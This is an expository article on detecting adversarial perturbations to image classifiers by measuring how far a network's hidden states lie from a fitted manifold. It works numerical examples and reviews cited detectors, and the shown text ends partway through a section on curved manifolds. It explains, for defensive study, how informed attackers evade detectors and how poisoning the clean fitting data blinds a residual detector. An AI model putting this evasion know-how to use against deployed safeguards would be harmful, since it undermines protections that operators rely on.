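# Detecting Adversarial Perturbations by Projecting a Neural Network's Hidden States onto a Low-Dimensional Manifold

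## Hidden states, adversarial perturbations and the manifold hypothesis

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to a neural network's input to cause a wrong output. A person may not notice the change, but the network gives a different answer with high confidence. One family of detectors looks for such changes in the network's hidden states, the values it computes between input and output. On ordinary inputs, these values tend to lie near a manifold, or surface, of fairly few dimensions. The detector's builder fits this manifold in advance, and the detector flags any new input whose hidden states are too far from it.

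According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently worked out how to generate these inputs for neural networks in 2013, and defending against them is still an unsolved problem. Larger models are still vulnerable. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which perturbed images fooled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, almost every time.

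### From input to hidden state

A network with T layers transforms its input in T steps. Write x_0 for the input, for example the list of brightness values in a photograph. Each layer takes the current list of numbers and produces the next one:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, θ_t), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

Here θ_t are the weights of layer t, which training has already fixed, so the rule is often shortened to x_{t+1} = f(x_t). The hidden state x_t is the vector of activations that the network computes at layer t for one input. Its dimension d can differ from layer to layer.

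Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control*, write a perturbed input as x_0 + εz, where z is the direction of the change and ε is its size. They take this notation from the study of dynamical systems, where a slight change to the starting point can change the whole later trajectory. The perturbed input produces its own sequence of hidden states, and a detector at layer t has to detect the perturbation from that sequence alone, without the clean original for comparison.

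### The size of a perturbation

In the best-known example of an adversarial perturbation, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after a faint pattern of noise is added, though the picture still looks like the same panda. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition that the altered input must lie within a small distance ε of the original and the predicted label must change.

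That distance needs a definition, and three are common. Let δ be the list of changes to the input values.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same perturbations quite differently. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255, gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.03, an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of about 96. Shifting a single value by 0.5 makes all three norms equal 0.5. The second change is therefore about sixteen times larger than the first by L-infinity but almost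 two hundred times smaller by L1.

*RobustBench* (Croce et al., 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, limits perturbations on CIFAR-10 to 8/255 in L-infinity norm and 0.5 in L2 norm. Researchers choose such limits so that no allowed perturbation should change an image's true label. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under all allowed perturbations. Researchers can't compute this exactly for a network of realistic size, so they run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

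Four attacks recur throughout the experiments on detection:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a quick attack that takes a single step.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, is its many-step counterpart and the most common test.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a perturbation that succeeds while staying as small as possible.
- AutoAttack is a fixed battery of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user.

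Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as a minimum test for any new defence. They ran it on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses all four attacks to evaluate its defence.

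A strong attack on a classifier can still be easy to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch AutoAttack at 8/255 almost perfectly, while other attacks with similar success rates are much harder to catch. A detection rate therefore means little unless the attack and its size limit are given.

### The manifold hypothesis

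Suppose dust covers a bedsheet hanging in a room. Locating a speck in the room takes three numbers. If we know where the sheet hangs, we need only two for a speck on it, one along the sheet's width and one along its height. A speck floating half a metre in front of the sheet stands out, even though its three coordinates are ordinary for the room.

The manifold hypothesis, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) state it in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, is that many high-dimensional datasets, such as images and text, lie on or near a manifold of far lower dimension than the space around them. A manifold is, roughly, a smooth surface of any number of dimensions. The idea has some intuitive appeal for images. A grid of pixels filled with random values practically never forms a face, so faces must occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pictures.

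Detectors of this kind rely on the same claim being true of hidden states. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) cites recent work on brains and artificial networks that describes neural activity as moving on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the layer has units. Chen and colleagues call this a well-accepted assumption.

The ambient dimension, d, is the number of coordinates of the hidden state, which is three in the case of the room. The embedding dimension, r, is the number of dimensions of the target manifold, the surface that the detector's builder fits to the clean hidden states. The builder picks r, which is smaller than d, and the right choice depends on the shape of the fitted surface as well as on the data. If the bedsheet hangs in folds, a curved surface with r = 2 can follow it, but a flat one leaves many clean specks some way off the plane.

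Schulte and Rügamer note that the validity of the manifold hypothesis "remains debated". *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that machine learning uses the term "manifold" loosely, for supposed surfaces that may not be smooth or have the same dimension everywhere. Schulte and Rügamer also cite evidence that image datasets lie on several disconnected manifolds, roughly one per class, each perhaps with its own dimension.

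The dimension is also hard to measure. The usual estimators work from the distances between neighbouring points, and when applied layer by layer they tend to give a dimension that rises in the early layers of a network and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the rise cannot be real, because almost every standard layer can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, and such a map cannot increase the dimension of the data. The estimates are therefore wrong even about which layers have the higher dimension, and it would be unwise to choose r from them. Detection can still work without knowing the true dimension, because it only requires clean hidden states to lie closer to the fitted surface than perturbed ones do, which can be tested directly.

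### The detector and its threshold

The method fits a target manifold to the hidden states of many clean inputs at some layer. It then measures how far each new input's hidden state lies from the manifold and flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The residual is the difference between a hidden state and its projection onto the target manifold, and the residual's squared length is the detection score. Principal component analysis gives a flat manifold, while a learned model can give a curved one. Fitting either kind requires only clean data, so the builder does not have to guess which attack will be used. Experiments are needed to determine whether attacks push hidden states off the manifold, and in which directions.

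The threshold can also be set using only clean data. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which describes an early detector of a different design, chooses a value that no more than 5% of legitimate inputs exceed. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* aims for 2% in the same way, but calibrates on 100 clean images, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores. The target rate holds only while the clean inputs in use resemble those used for calibration. A large residual may come from either of the two kinds of anomaly that Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues distinguish in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (2020): intentional ones, which an attacker designs, and unintentional ones, such as a picture of something absent from the training data.

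### Hits, false alarms and rare attacks

A detector flags inputs that score above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Suppose five clean inputs have scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four adversarial inputs have scores 5, 7, 8 and 9. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector flags all four adversarial inputs and one clean input, so its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 20%. With a threshold of 6.5, it flags three adversarial inputs and no clean ones, so the rates fall to 75% and 0%.

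The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it summarizes the curve in one number, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. This area equals the probability that a randomly drawn adversarial input scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, so the area is 0.95.

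This number averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, and does not depend on how common attacks are. If a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% receives 100,000 inputs, 100 of them adversarial, it catches 95 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean inputs. That produces 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is genuine. On a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, a common design in research, 95% of the detector's alarms would be genuine. For the 100,000 inputs to produce about as many false alarms as real ones, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.1% while the true positive rate stayed at 95%.

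Security researchers call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy, after a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) considers one large network that carries about 120 million packets an hour. False alarms on 0.37% of them would total about 443,000 an hour. If each analyst handled twelve alerts an hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. An image classifier usually handles far less traffic, but the same arithmetic applies, so a detector's true positive rate at a low, stated false positive rate is more useful for judging it than the area alone.

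### What the attacker knows

All these rates also depend on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker attacks the network without knowing that a detector is present. An informed attacker knows both the network and the detector, and searches for a perturbation that changes the network's output while keeping the detection score under the threshold.

This distinction differs from the usual one between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and observe outputs. An attacker can know every weight of the classifier and still be oblivious to a detector attached to it. NIST classes attacks that take the defence into account, called adaptive attacks, as white-box. It also observes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that researchers had tested on weak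 attackers. A high detection rate for standard FGSM or PGD measures a detector's performance against oblivious attackers.

### Detecting an input and classifying it correctly

A detector only has to flag a perturbed image of a panda, without identifying the panda, whereas a robust classifier has to label the image "panda" despite the perturbation. Detection looks like the easier task, and for a long time most researchers treated it that way.

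Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that detecting worst-case perturbations is not much easier than classifying the perturbed inputs correctly. He calls a detector robust on a clean input x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. He turns any such detector into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the perturbed input, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the perturbed input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because x itself is in range. Any input it finds is within ε of x, so the detector must label it correctly.

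The search is far too slow to run in practice, but the construction can be used to check claims about detectors. A detector that achieves 90% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier, however slow, that achieves 90% at 4/255, while the best classifiers of the time trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed at the time. He concludes that such claims should be treated with as much suspicion as claims of an equally large improvement in classification. The theorem covers every perturbation within the limit, including those that only an informed attacker would find, so the check does not apply to a detector that has to stop only oblivious attackers.

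## Measuring distance from a principal subspace

The simplest manifold to project onto is a flat one. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and the first r of these directions span a flat space called a principal subspace. Fitting it requires averaging the points and doing a standard matrix computation, but no further network training.

### Fitting the subspace and scoring a state

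To set up the detector at one layer, the builder

1. runs n clean inputs through the network and records the hidden state of each, a vector of d numbers;
2. computes the mean μ of these states and subtracts it from every one;
3. computes the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ, where the sum runs over the n states;
4. finds the eigenvectors u_1, …, u_d of C, which are perpendicular directions of length 1, and sorts them by their eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_d;
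5. keeps the first r eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix V, and forms P = VVᵀ and Q = I − P, where I is the identity matrix;
6. scores clean states with s(x) = ‖Q(x − μ)‖² and sets the threshold at a quantile of those scores.

The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the clean states along u_i. Multiplying x − μ by Vᵀ gives r coordinates within the subspace, and multiplying those by V turns them back into a vector of d numbers. P(x − μ) is therefore the point of the subspace closest to x − μ. What remains, Q(x − μ), is the residual, which stands at right angles to the subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem the score also equals

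‖x − μ‖² − ‖Vᵀ(x − μ)‖²,

and this form needs only V. At a layer with d = 4,096 and r = 100, V has about 410,000 entries and Q nearly 17 million.

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same squared length, which they call reconstruction error, to detect images unlike a classifier's training data. As they note, PCA can be defined equivalently as finding the subspace that keeps the most variance or the one that minimizes the average reconstruction error. The second definition explains why PCA suits a detector. Of all flat surfaces with r dimensions, the principal subspace gives the clean states the lowest average score.

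### Choosing r and the threshold

The usual rule for r looks at retained variance, the fraction

(λ_1 + … + λ_r) / (λ_1 + … + λ_d).

The builder chooses the smallest r that retains a set share of the variance, commonly 99%. The average score of the states used for fitting equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so with a 99% threshold, that average is at most 1% of the total variance. Because this choice of r uses only clean data, it may not be the best one for detecting attacks, as a later section discusses.

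The threshold should come from clean states not used to fit the subspace. The subspace fits the states used to compute it a little too closely, especially when n is not much larger than d, so their scores are too low. With 1,000 held-out states and a target false positive rate of 5%, the builder sorts the scores in ascending order and sets the threshold just above the 950th. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) also suggest the 95th percentile of clean validation scores for *MaRS*, a detector for unfamiliar medical images.

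### A worked example

Take a layer with only three units, so d = 3. The mean is 0, and the clean states vary along three perpendicular directions:

- (0.6, 0.8, 0), with variance 25;
- (−0.8, 0.6, 0), with variance 0.16;
- (0, 0, 1), with variance 0.01.

The total variance is 25.17. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) alone retains 99.3% of it, so the 99% rule gives r = 1, and the principal subspace is a line.

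The clean state (3, 4, 0.1) has coordinate 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the line, so its projection is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). The residual is (0, 0, 0.1), and the score is 0.01.

Suppose an attack adds (−0.8, 0.6, 0) to this state, a change of length 1. The new state is (2.2, 4.6, 0.1). Its coordinate along the line is still 5, so the projection is still (3, 4, 0), but the residual is now (−0.8, 0.6, 0.1). The score rises to 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 1.01. If the clean states follow a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of them score below 0.6, so a detector with that threshold flags the attack.

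Suppose the attack adds (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead, again a change of length 1. The state becomes (3.6, 4.8, 0.1). Its coordinate along the line becomes 6, and its projection becomes (3.6, 4.8, 0). The residual is still (0, 0, 0.1), so the score stays at 0.01. This change is entirely in-manifold, whereas (−0.8, 0.6, 0) is entirely off-manifold. Most perturbations have both parts, and only the off-manifold part can alter the score.

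The in-manifold part of a perturbation can also be arbitrarily long without changing the score. Adding (600, 800, 0) moves the state far beyond the clean data but leaves the score at 0.01. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that for PCA in general, given any distance, some points at least that far from all the normal data have a reconstruction error of exactly zero.

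The example also shows why the fitting data must be clean. Suppose an attacker has tampered with a tenth of the fitting states by pushing each of them 5 units along (0, 0, 1). The variance in that direction rises from 0.01 to about 2.26. The line through (0.6, 0.8, 0) now retains only 91% of the total variance, so the 99% rule keeps two directions, and one of them is (0, 0, 1). Perturbations along (0, 0, 1) then no longer increase the measured distance from the subspace.

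*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) reports such a failure in controllers for mobile-phone networks. The defence projects a controller's inputs onto a subspace of clean states to remove the triggers of hidden backdoors. Against one poisoning attack, a subspace fitted to clean data recovered 99.9% of what the controller had lost to the attack, while one fitted to data with 10% contamination recovered nothing. But projecting onto either subspace completely removed triggers that lay outside the clean one, even though the two subspaces differed by an average angle of about 79 degrees.

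### Dividing by the variance

The plain residual treats all discarded directions alike. In the example, the clean states have a standard deviation of 0.4 along (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and 0.1 along (0, 0, 1). A step of 0.4 is therefore only one standard deviation along the first direction but four along the second, yet the plain score rises by a similar amount in either case.

To correct this, write y_i = u_iᵀ(x − μ) for the coordinate of a state along the i-th eigenvector. Three scores then differ only in which terms they add up and whether they divide by the variance:

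- the plain residual is the sum of y_i² over the discarded directions, i = r + 1 to d;
- the variance-weighted residual is the sum of y_i²/λ_i over the same directions;
- the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of y_i²/λ_i over all directions, i = 1 to d.

The table gives all three for the clean state (3, 4, 0.1) and four perturbed versions of it. The last row lists the thresholds that 95% of clean states would fall below if they were Gaussian.

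| Change to the state | Plain residual | Variance-weighted residual | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.01 | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 2.44 |
| (0, 0, 0.4) | 0.25 | 25 | 26 |
| (12, 16, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 26 |
| 5% threshold | 0.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

The plain residual misses the change (0, 0, 0.4) because 0.25 is an ordinary score for a clean state. Weighting makes the residual for this change the largest in the table. Only the Mahalanobis distance detects (12, 16, 0), which moves the state 20 units, or four standard deviations, along the subspace. Even the Mahalanobis distance misses (0.6, 0.8, 0), which moves the state by a fifth of a standard deviation and leaves it among normal neighbours.

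Di Salvo and colleagues tested the effect of weighting on frozen features of medical images. They replaced the principal subspace with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild a state, and weighted the residual by its full covariance matrix. On clean images, fewer than a third of the directions held more than 90% of the residuals' variance. Unfamiliar images stood out mainly in the other directions, where their excess over clean images was 1.64 times as large as in the high-variance directions.

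Weighting raised the average area under the ROC curve from 0.816 to 0.860. But the plain PCA residual reached 0.850 on the same images, so most of the gain made up for the loss from switching to an autoencoder. On skin-lesion images, the hardest test, even the weighted score's area was only 0.592. None of the images came from an attacker, so the experiment supports weighting for detecting unfamiliar data but doesn't show whether it helps detect adversarial perturbations.

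Dividing by a variance can also magnify estimation errors, because the smallest eigenvalues are the hardest to estimate and an error in a number close to zero becomes a large error in its reciprocal. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), which addresses unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data, avoids this problem by working inside the subspace. It gives each class a 16-dimensional subspace, adds 0.001 to the variances before dividing, and measures how unusual a state's 16 coordinates are for its predicted class. It discards the residual. In the example, such a score would catch (12, 16, 0) but miss (0, 0, 0.4), so it complements a score based on the residual.

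### Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class

A classifier's hidden states usually form one cluster per class, particularly in the last layers. A single mean for all of them may then lie in an empty region between clusters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure the distance to the nearest class. They compute a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, from the deviations of the states from their own class means. The distance is

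min_c (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

Lee and colleagues based this choice on the network's final step, the softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class, the class probabilities have exactly the same mathematical form as the softmax. The features of a softmax classifier might therefore follow such distributions. To check this, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean by this distance, which was about as accurate as using the original classifier.

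The method adds two steps to the basic distance measurement. It first shifts the input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance to the nearest class, which tends to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It then computes the distance at many layers and combines the results in a weighted sum. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the basic distance detected 54.5% of unfamiliar inputs (photographs of house numbers) at a 5% false positive rate. With both additions, the method detected 96.4%.

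Lee and colleagues fitted the weights in the sum with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on both clean and attacked images. The full method therefore needs examples of attacks, whereas the plain residual is trained on clean data alone. To see whether the method could handle attacks absent from the fitting, they fitted the weights on FGSM images only and tested on three other attacks: the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD; DeepFool, which looks for the shortest way across a class boundary; and the Carlini-Wagner attack. For a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the areas under the curve were 0.989, 0.781 and 0.939, respectively. With weights fitted to the attack being tested, they were 0.996, 0.916 and 0.958.

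The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini-Wagner attacks caught while 95% of clean images pass, but the results table gives the same figure as an area under the curve. An area of 0.958 is compatible with a much lower detection rate at a 5% false positive rate.

### Why low-variance directions carry the signal

The Gaussian clouds describe real features poorly. The softmax compares states mainly by their angle, so each class stretches outwards from the centre in its own direction, and the classes cannot share a covariance matrix. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) set out to explain why the method still works in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*

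One experiment split the principal components of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's 512-dimensional final features into two groups, 1 to 9 and 10 to 512. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate with either all 512 components or just the first nine. With only components 10 to 512, its accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. So nearly all the information the network uses to distinguish the classes lies in the first nine components.

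For detection, by contrast, the later components were more useful. With house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the Mahalanobis distance over all components had an area under the curve of 0.939. Components 10 to 512 alone gave 0.941, while the first nine gave 0.881, less than straight-line distance at 0.893. Measuring from a single overall mean instead of the class means also gave 0.939. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the distance works because of information the classifier hardly uses, contrary to the reasoning that originally motivated it.

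This is plausible because λ_i is tiny in directions where clean states barely vary, so even a small deviation there makes y_i²/λ_i large. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that both unfamiliar images and FGSM images spread more widely than clean ones along these directions. An oblivious attacker considers only the network's output and so has no reason to prevent this.

They then ran the test on adversarial images, using the input shift and layer combination that Lee and colleagues introduced. The table shows the areas under the curve for a ResNet when the layer weights come from the same attack as the test images. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

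| Data and score | FGSM | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class means | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.914 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, one mean | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10, one mean, components from the 10th on | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-100, class means | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.853 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100, one mean | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.735 | 0.904 |
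| CIFAR-100, one mean, components from the 10th on | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.735 | 0.902 |

The score with one mean and components from the 10th on is the variance-weighted residual with r = 9, so the table is direct evidence that distance from a principal subspace can detect adversarial perturbations, at least when the attacker is oblivious. Leaving out the nine leading components barely lowers any area in the table, but leaving out the class means has a larger effect on CIFAR-100, where the area for DeepFool falls from 0.853 to 0.735. One flat surface around one centre seems too crude a model of a hundred clusters to detect the attack that makes the smallest moves across class boundaries as well.

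How far this carries over to newer networks is uncertain. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested Mahalanobis detectors on a wide range of pretrained image models, using unfamiliar images instead of attacks. They recomputed the false positive rate using only the K highest-variance directions, then only the K lowest. One vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi would predict. Some models came close to their best rate with just a few leading directions, and others needed most of the spectrum. A builder would therefore need to check whether the signal is in the low-variance directions of their own network.

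The lengths of the state vectors can also make the score less reliable. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Mueller and Hein report false positive rates of 58.2% and 31.3% for two broadly similar models on the same unfamiliar images. They attribute the problem to vector lengths that do not follow the distribution implied by Gaussian clusters, and they scale every state to the same length before measuring. Rescaling does not help every score. The weighted autoencoder residual of Di Salvo and colleagues did worse on states taken after the network's last normalization step, which evens out the differences in variance that the weighting relies on.

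### The first tests, on input images

Researchers looked for attacks in low-variance components well before the Mahalanobis detectors, first in the images themselves. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) applied PCA to the pixels of clean training images. It divided each PCA coefficient of a new image by its standard deviation, giving y_i/√λ_i, and used the variance of the last coefficients as the score (the 2,500th to the 3,072nd for CIFAR-10). If these coefficients average about zero, the score is the variance-weighted residual divided by the number of discarded directions.

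Adversarial images put far more weight on these low-ranked components than clean images do. The area under the curve was 1.00 for FGSM on the image collections CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and MNIST (handwritten digits). For an iterative attack, it was 0.928 on CIFAR-10, 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.00 on MNIST. On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average.

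A number like that suggests division by something very close to zero, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced it to the blank border of MNIST images. The digits are centred in a 28 × 28 grid, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly 0. The last principal components consist almost entirely of those pixels, and the final 74 of the 784 together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack that leaves a trace of grey near the edge therefore gets an enormous score. The difference is real, but it comes from how MNIST was constructed and has little to do with adversarial perturbations as such. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, Carlini and Wagner saw no detectable difference between clean images and those from their own attack.

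In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2020), Jere, Herbig and colleagues later applied PCA to single images, treating each row of pixels as a data point. They rebuilt each image from its leading components and recorded how many components the network needed to settle on its final label, and how confident it was at that point. A classifier trained on these two numbers for one attack and one network averaged 93.36% accuracy on other attacks and networks. The method needs adversarial examples for training, and it measures how an attack's effect builds up across the components of one image rather than the image's distance from clean data.

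### Hidden layers and a cascade of detectors

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to a network's hidden states. They examined layer 14, the first fully connected layer, of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers. They used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to test classifiers, and 4,000 adversarial images made with L-BFGS, one of the earliest attacks.

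Along the top two components, the adversarial images were indistinguishable from the normal ones, lying in the same region and if anything a little closer to its centre. Along components 3,547 and 3,844, some adversarial images lay 5 or 10 standard deviations out, where a Gaussian distribution has almost no points. Li and Li found similar outliers throughout the components with the least variance. Adversarial images varied less than normal ones along the first 500 to 700 components, and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500.

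A classifier built on the tail components separated the two kinds of image with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li still dropped it, reasoning that an informed attacker could remove the traces there without weakening the attack, because the tail contributes almost nothing to the network's decision. Kamoi and Kobayashi later quantified how little these directions matter for the label with their 20.5% figure.

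Li and Li instead used the earlier, convolutional layers, where each filter produces its own small image. They treated the positions in these filter images as a sample and summarized it with the average absolute value of each normalized PCA coefficient and the minimum, maximum and quartiles of each filter's output. At each layer, they trained a support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, to separate normal from adversarial images using these summaries.

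Li and Li linked these classifiers in a cascade. If the first one labels an image normal, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise the image goes to the next layer's classifier, and the cascade flags it as adversarial only if every classifier labels it suspicious. This saves computation when most images are easy, and they found that the first layer's classifier could accept more than 80% of normal images without accepting any adversarial ones. On new L-BFGS images, the cascade was 90.7% accurate for VGG-16 and 83.4% accurate for the older AlexNet.

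Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and tested it with their own, stronger attack. They trained the detector on images from that attack and did not design the attack to evade it. On MNIST, the first layer's classifier caught 62% of adversarial images with a false positive rate of 37%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% with a false positive rate of 40%, which is not much better than flagging images at random. The whole cascade wrongly flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet, the dataset Li and Li had used, but they point to evidence that networks trained on ImageNet are even easier to attack.

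The way a cascade combines its stages explains these last figures. Carlini and Wagner describe one that accepts an image only if every stage accepts it, so a single alarm is enough for rejection. If stage i wrongly flags a fraction f_i of clean images, and the stages err independently, a clean image gets through with probability (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2)…(1 − f_K). The false positive rate of the whole is

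F = 1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2)…(1 − f_K).

If every stage has a false positive rate of 37%, F is 60% after two stages, 75% after three, 90% after five and 94% after six. At 40% per stage, it exceeds 98% after eight. Real stages do not err independently or at equal rates, but this shows how quickly a mediocre first stage can lead to the rates that Carlini and Wagner measured. Even at 1% each, thirteen layers would together flag about 12% of clean images. To keep the total at 5%, each layer's rate would have to stay below about 0.4%.

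Li and Li themselves describe the opposite rule, in which all stages must agree to raise an alarm. The false positive rate is then the product f_1 f_2…f_K, which shrinks with every stage, but so does the true positive rate. The first stage on MNIST catches 62% of attacks and wrongly flags 37% of clean images. Five independent stages like it would wrongly flag only 0.7% of clean images but catch only 9% of attacks. Li and Li guarded against this by setting each threshold so that its stage kept 97% or 98% of the adversarial images. That works only if a stage can reach such a rate and still clear many normal images. The MNIST stage is far from meeting this condition, and neither rule can make a good detector out of stages like it.

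### Following an input's nearest neighbours through the layers

A detector can also use several layers without making a separate decision at each one. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, start from the observation that an adversarial image's representation must shift from resembling its original class in the early layers to resembling the class the attacker wants by the last layer.

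Katzir and Elovici project the hidden states of clean images at each layer onto the first 100 principal components, a number they found by trial and error. They label a new image at each layer using its five nearest clean neighbours in the projected space. This gives the image a sequence of labels, such as cat, dog, dog, dog. They use clean images to estimate how often the label changes between each layer and the next. Changes are common in the early layers, while the network is still separating the classes, and rare near the end.

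The score is the log-likelihood of the sequence, which is the sum of log p_i over the steps where the label changes and log(1 − p_i) over the steps where it doesn't. Here p_i is the usual frequency of change at step i. For example, if the frequencies at four steps are 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, an image whose label changes only at the first step scores about −1.2, and one whose label changes only at the last step scores about −5.4. The detector flags images that score below a cutoff.

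Katzir and Elovici use PCA in the opposite way from a residual detector, keeping the leading components and discarding the residual. Their score can therefore respond to a move along the principal subspace, provided the move carries the hidden state into another class's neighbourhood. The area under the curve against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. They chose the cutoff using both clean and adversarial images.

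*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) uses a similar idea with a continuous measure, the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the class centres, tracked from layer to layer. On a small ResNet, a threshold chosen from both clean and adversarial images detected 80.28% of the adversarial ones.

Katzir and Elovici also examined which clean images set off false alarms. Their CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.3% of clean images, but those images made up roughly 30% to 40% of the false positives. The labels of these images keep changing into the last ten layers, much as those of adversarial images do. Excluding the mislabeled images raises the area under the curve from 0.92 to 0.95, the figure in the paper's abstract. For someone running the classifier, an alarm on an image the network mislabels is hardly a mistake, even though it counts as a false positive.

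## Learned manifolds: autoencoders and nonlinear maps

A principal subspace is flat, so it fits badly when clean hidden states lie on a curved surface. For example, suppose a layer has three units and its clean states lie evenly around the circle of points (cos θ, sin θ, 0). The angle θ alone specifies each state. But the variance is 0.5 along each of the first two axes, so one principal direction retains only half the total variance, and the 99% rule gives r = 2. The principal subspace is then the whole plane of the circle, including the centre, where no clean states lie.

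The table gives squared distances from a line along the first axis, from the plane, and from the circle itself.

| State | Line (r = 1) | Plane (r = 2) | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), clean | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0), the centre | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 4, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 |
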